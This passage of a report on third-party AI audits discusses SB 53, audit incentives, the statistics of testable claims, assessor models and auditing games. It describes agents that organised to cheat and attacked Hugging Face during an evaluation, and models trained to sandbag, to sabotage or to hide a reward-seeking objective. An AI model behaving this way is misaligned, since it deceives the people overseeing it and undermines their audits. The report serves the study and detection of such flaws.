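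California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require a third-party assessment. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much they involved third-party evaluators. A company could apparently comply by disclosing that it used no third-party evaluators.

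SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents attacked during an evaluation.

The two sets of rules also cover different risks. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while SB 53 covers both only partly. The code also partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which SB 53 leaves out.

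### What auditors examine besides responses

A finding about one system can be correct and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may test the public chatbot and miss an internal model with wider permissions, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. A secure public interface also doesn't stop thieves from copying the model's weights from a poorly protected server.

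Formal definitions can cover some of these cases by counting components such as tools and filters as part of "the system". But querying a known system cannot show that the company has no others. At the higher assurance levels, auditors would therefore compare the computing power available to the company with the uses it reports. A large unexplained gap might indicate an undisclosed training run.

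Documents can show whether a company followed its own rules. Suppose a maker of delivery robots promises that its safety team will approve every software update. An auditor can check the approval records for this, whereas test deliveries would show only how the updated robot performs. The records may be false, which is one reason auditors also interview staff.

Interviews can show that a project was a mistake from the start. The document tagger could have labelled every document correctly and still been useless. One person who worked on it told Kim and colleagues that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and another said the business had been eager to show that it was doing something with AI.

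But interviews are also subject to error. Staff had changed during both projects that Kim and colleagues studied, and one user of the housing tool found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Some of the experts also warned that different assessors might reach different judgements. Two assessors could grade the same projects independently to find out how often that happens.

### An experiment on auditors' incentives

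In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would produce more honest reports.

Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the others continued as before. The new system made four changes:

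1. Auditors were assigned to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

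An AI evaluator may depend on a company even if the company pays it nothing. METR took no payment for investigating the attack, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, but it still needs companies to give it access. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access might remove this pressure, but a central fund would not. One expert told Kim and colleagues that they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance voluntarily.

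Repeat measurements are also harder to arrange for AI. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare them with a legal limit. A second assessor of an AI system needs the same version of it, the same tasks and the same judge. If the original report does not identify these, nobody can tell whether a different result means the first assessor was wrong.

### Whether formal definitions make audits too narrow

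If auditors have to specify tasks, a judge and a margin of error, they may neglect whatever is hard to score. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk, and that a company can use a narrow scope to meet its commitments in form but not in substance. The attack on Hugging Face shows what scores can miss. ExploitGym's scorer would have recorded which tasks the agents solved, but the important discovery was that hundreds of them had organised themselves to cheat. Probably no one would have written a judge to detect that in advance.

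But omitting the scope from a report does not broaden the audit. If a report does not mention safeguards, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor examined them and found no problems or never examined them. METR published its seven questions and a list of exclusions, so critics could see what the investigation had left out. Readers can also use a stated scope to check other accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. According to METR, the period began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

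A precise scope does not have to involve scores either. One verified example is enough to show that agents tried to conceal their actions. The researchers could have concluded that none did only if they had nearly complete records and a reliable way to search them.

According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, called for audits to cover entire sociotechnical systems, meaning the people and institutions as well as the technology, while keeping clear targets and objectives. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to set criteria in advance but be free to change the scope when they discover something unexpected. The final report should list anything the auditors excluded and explain why, including cases where the company denied them access.

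The objection is more convincing when time is short. An auditor with three weeks and a long list of required measurements may have no time left to follow up on something odd. A contract could reserve some days for open-ended investigation. The auditor would then report where it looked, for how long and what it found, without giving a margin of error for that part.

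## Which claims the definitions make testable

An auditor might conclude that an online shop's AI assistant "handles customer requests safely". After an incident, the shop and its critics could disagree about whether this was true, because the conclusion does not specify which requests the auditor tried, what counts as safe, or how many failures are acceptable. An assessor who fills in the parts of a formal definition can turn this conclusion into a claim that evidence could contradict.

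### One vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose the assistant is a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds. The assessor could write instead:

> Version 4.2 of the assistant, with its order and refund tools, gives an unsafe first response to fewer than 1% of the requests that customers sent in October.

The task family is the October requests, each with equal weight. The claim covers only first responses. The assessor can't replay whole conversations from the records because a customer's next message depends on the assistant's reply. The judge is a checklist, under which a response is unsafe if it reveals another customer's details, pays a refund that the shop's rules forbid, or recommends a dangerous use of a product. Two people apply the checklist separately, and a third settles disagreements. The threshold is 1%, and the assessor accepts a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict.

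The assessor then draws 1,000 October requests at random and runs them in a copy of the shop's system, so that no real money is at stake. If the true rate were exactly 1%, there would be about a 3% chance of 4 or fewer unsafe responses, and about a 5% chance of 16 or more. This gives three possible verdicts:

| Unsafe responses in 1,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Supported |
| 5 to 15 | Undecided |
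| 16 or more | Refuted |

An undecided verdict is common with this many tests. If the assistant's true rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, the claim has only a 44% chance of being supported. With 5,000 requests, the chance rises to about 99%. Smaller tests may be unable to reach a verdict. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a model does better on published benchmark questions than on fresh versions of them. When the researchers planted a 10-percentage-point advantage on a set of school maths problems, audits with 100 problems never detected it, while audits with 200 detected it 95% of the time. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from a report that "found no evidence" of an advantage after 100 problems.

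The judge's errors can also decide the outcome. If it wrongly marks one safe response in 200 as unsafe, a perfect assistant will look like one whose true rate of unsafe responses is 0.5%, and the audit will usually end undecided. Repeated audits also make false alarms more likely. In simulations in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), an honest provider that faced four audits, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, got at least one false alarm in 16.5% to 19.5% of cases. Dividing the 5% among the four audits brought this down to 6.5% or less, but a stricter standard also makes real violations harder to establish.

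Other versions of the sentence need different evidence:

| Claim about the assistant | What would refute it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It handles requests safely | Nothing, until someone defines "safely" | Nothing, for the same reason |
| It is unsafe on fewer than 1% of October requests | 16 unsafe responses in 1,000 | At most 4 in 1,000 |
| It is unsafe on fewer than 1% of next year's requests | Enough unsafe responses next year | October's results, if next year's requests will be similar |
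| It never responds unsafely to any request | One unsafe response | No finite number of tests |
| Some request makes it reveal another customer's details | No finite number of tests | One such response |

A shop would most like to advertise that the assistant never responds unsafely. Tests of some inputs cannot establish this claim for the others, as the earlier impossibility theorem shows. The same request can also get different responses by chance, so even a million safe responses to it do not prove that the next one will be safe. The shop can still test the claim in one direction, because a single unsafe response disproves it.

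### Testing an assessment by its predictions

One way to test an assessment is to use it to predict results on tasks that nobody has run yet. Suppose an assessment implies that the assistant will handle 90% of 200 new requests correctly, or 180. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 8, so if the assistant handles only 150, either the assessment was wrong or something has changed since it was made.

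An assessor model, a program distinct from the assessor who runs the tests, makes such a prediction for each task separately. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. *PredictaBoard* (2025) defines an assessor model as a function a: I → [0, 1], where I is the set of possible inputs and a(i) is the estimated probability that the system's output for input i will be valid. *Beyond the high score* (2025) gives a more general version that takes descriptions of a system and a task and returns a probability for every possible score.

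Developers train an assessor model on a system's past test results to predict its chance of success on a new request. A shop using the system could then have its staff answer any request with a predicted chance of success below, say, 90%. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small model predicted a larger model's results well enough to screen out almost half of the larger model's failures before anyone ran it.

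The hard part is predicting results on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe each question by how much it demands of the system. They wrote 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. The method has four steps:

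1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every question from 0 to 5 or above on each scale, following written rules.
2. The researchers run the system on the questions and record which answers are correct.
3. For each scale, they plot how success falls as the demand rises, using only questions whose other demands are no higher. The system's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
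4. They train an assessor model to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

They applied this to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people, with an average agreement index of 0.86 out of 1.

The scales can explain the results of one small reasoning model, which had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It answered 90.5% of the questions correctly in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems that typically demand level 2 or less on these scales, and 13.3% in a set of hard olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so either score alone would be misleading about what the model could do.

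Zhou and colleagues report how well the predictions rank successes above failures (AUROC) and their calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both matter, because an assessor model that always predicts the system's average success rate is well calibrated on familiar tasks but has an AUROC of only 0.5. These are the averages across the 15 models, which give more weight to the more accurate ones:

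| Questions predicted | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From withheld tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From withheld benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports about 88% accuracy. This seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not the share of correct predictions on new tasks.

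The 2025 preprint of the study suggests that predictions get worse on new benchmarks because the 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and because there are too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. The shortage of very hard questions has probably become a bigger problem, since the strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1 and models in late 2026 are much more capable. *Scales++* (2025) later used 16 of the scales to choose small sets of test questions.

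### Whether good prediction shows that a capability was measured

Under the functional definition of capability, an assessor only needs to predict scores accurately across the whole task family. Other theories of capability require more. The memorising model from earlier had seen 100 published sums in training. An assessor model given a list of those sums could predict its successes almost perfectly, but those successes would come from recall rather than an ability to add.

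In Zhou and colleagues' results, good prediction on familiar tasks does not show that the scales correspond to real abilities, because a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions also reached an AUROC of 0.84 on those tasks without any scale for reasoning or knowledge. The results on withheld tasks are more informative. There the fine-tuned model fell to 0.79 while the scales gave 0.81, and the gap widened on withheld benchmarks. Patterns specific to particular questions are less useful on new ones, so this is some evidence that the scales describe something more general.

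The evidence that there are 18 separate abilities is weaker. According to the preprint, six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set, but the published version reports that none of the smaller sets it tried came close in predictive or explanatory power. Some of the scales also rise and fall together across the questions, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers could separate them by changing one demand at a time. For example, if they rewrote questions to need more steps of logic but no more knowledge, a system with low logical ability should fail more often, while one with low knowledge but high logical ability should do about as well as before.

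### Testing an assessment with planted flaws

Auditing games test whether an auditor would notice a flaw that the system hides, which predicting success doesn't show. Organisers train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can count how often auditors miss it, and these misses are evidence against the audit protocol's soundness. If they include models without the flaw, they can also count false alarms, which are evidence against its completeness.

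In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four auditing teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not. Part of that advantage may be specific to this study. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* points out that some of the training documents more or less stated the objective, so an auditor who found one would understand most of the answer.

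*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by adding benign models. Two of its five models were sandbagging, which means hiding their abilities by performing badly on certain tests. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three benign ones.

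The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some benign ones, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. In the final verdicts, listed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging Paper*, a LessWrong post about the game, the auditors caught the sandbagging model they had missed before but now cleared the other one, and they still accused two benign models. Two of the five verdicts were correct, while coin tosses would average 2.5.

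Auditors did much better in a January 2026 game, though against models that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of other transcripts. The researcher normally evaluates Anthropic's models before release, so this tested an internal audit rather than a third-party one.

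| Game | Flawed models | Flaws found | Benign models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | 1 | By 3 of 4 teams | No benign models |
| Sandbagging, without training | 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, with training | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Sabotage, agent alone | 3 | 1 | Not reported |
| Sabotage, agent and researcher | 3 | 3 | 0 of 2 |

Such small games provide little information about error rates. A method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three, and one that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would have about the same chance of clearing two out of two.

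Automated auditors make larger games practical. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used 56 models and 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They had an agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many text openings for the target to continue.

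Access to internals helped less than one might expect from the 2025 game. On the easiest models to audit, tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about 4 points. The agent sometimes followed false leads from noisy tools instead of asking useful questions. A more skilled auditor might gain more from the same access. Unlike some of the 2025 auditors, this agent also had no training data to search.

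These success rates also leave out false alarms, which would matter in a real audit. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right, even if the other nine were wrong. If an auditor knew the 14 behaviours and named ten at random, it would succeed 71% of the time.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) instead fixes the false-alarm rate at 10% and looks for unusual patterns of answers. With plain instructions to underperform, the method flagged 10 of 11 runs with targeted underperformance but only 2 of 11 with uniform underperformance, probably because the latter looks like ordinary weakness. Even at the higher detection rate, most flags can be wrong if flaws are rare. If 5 in 100 systems have the flaw, the method will correctly flag about 4.5 of them and wrongly flag 9.5 others, so only about a third of its flags will be right.

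### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

An auditor who finds planted flaws may still miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after this training revealed the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as agents that could only use prompts. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Auditing games that use such models may therefore exaggerate how much access to internals helps.

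Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The training had damaged the models' general conversation and made their reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. When Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, one interpretability tool improved most at identifying the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another set of 19 models, the same tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. An auditor's success therefore depends partly on how the organisers planted the flaw, and a test with planted flaws can overstate or understate the auditor's ability.

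The same uncertainty applies to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have noticed. A system that learned to sandbag on its own might leave more evidence, but it might also resist the further training that easily restored performance in the game.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes testing auditors on natural flaws that became known only after release. For example, an auditor could examine the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was too eager to please users. The auditor, whether a person or a model, would have to be unaware of the withdrawal. Such an audit would test whether methods that work on planted flaws also work on a product that millions of people used. It would not give a full count of the flaws the auditor missed,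 because nobody knows what other flaws the model had.
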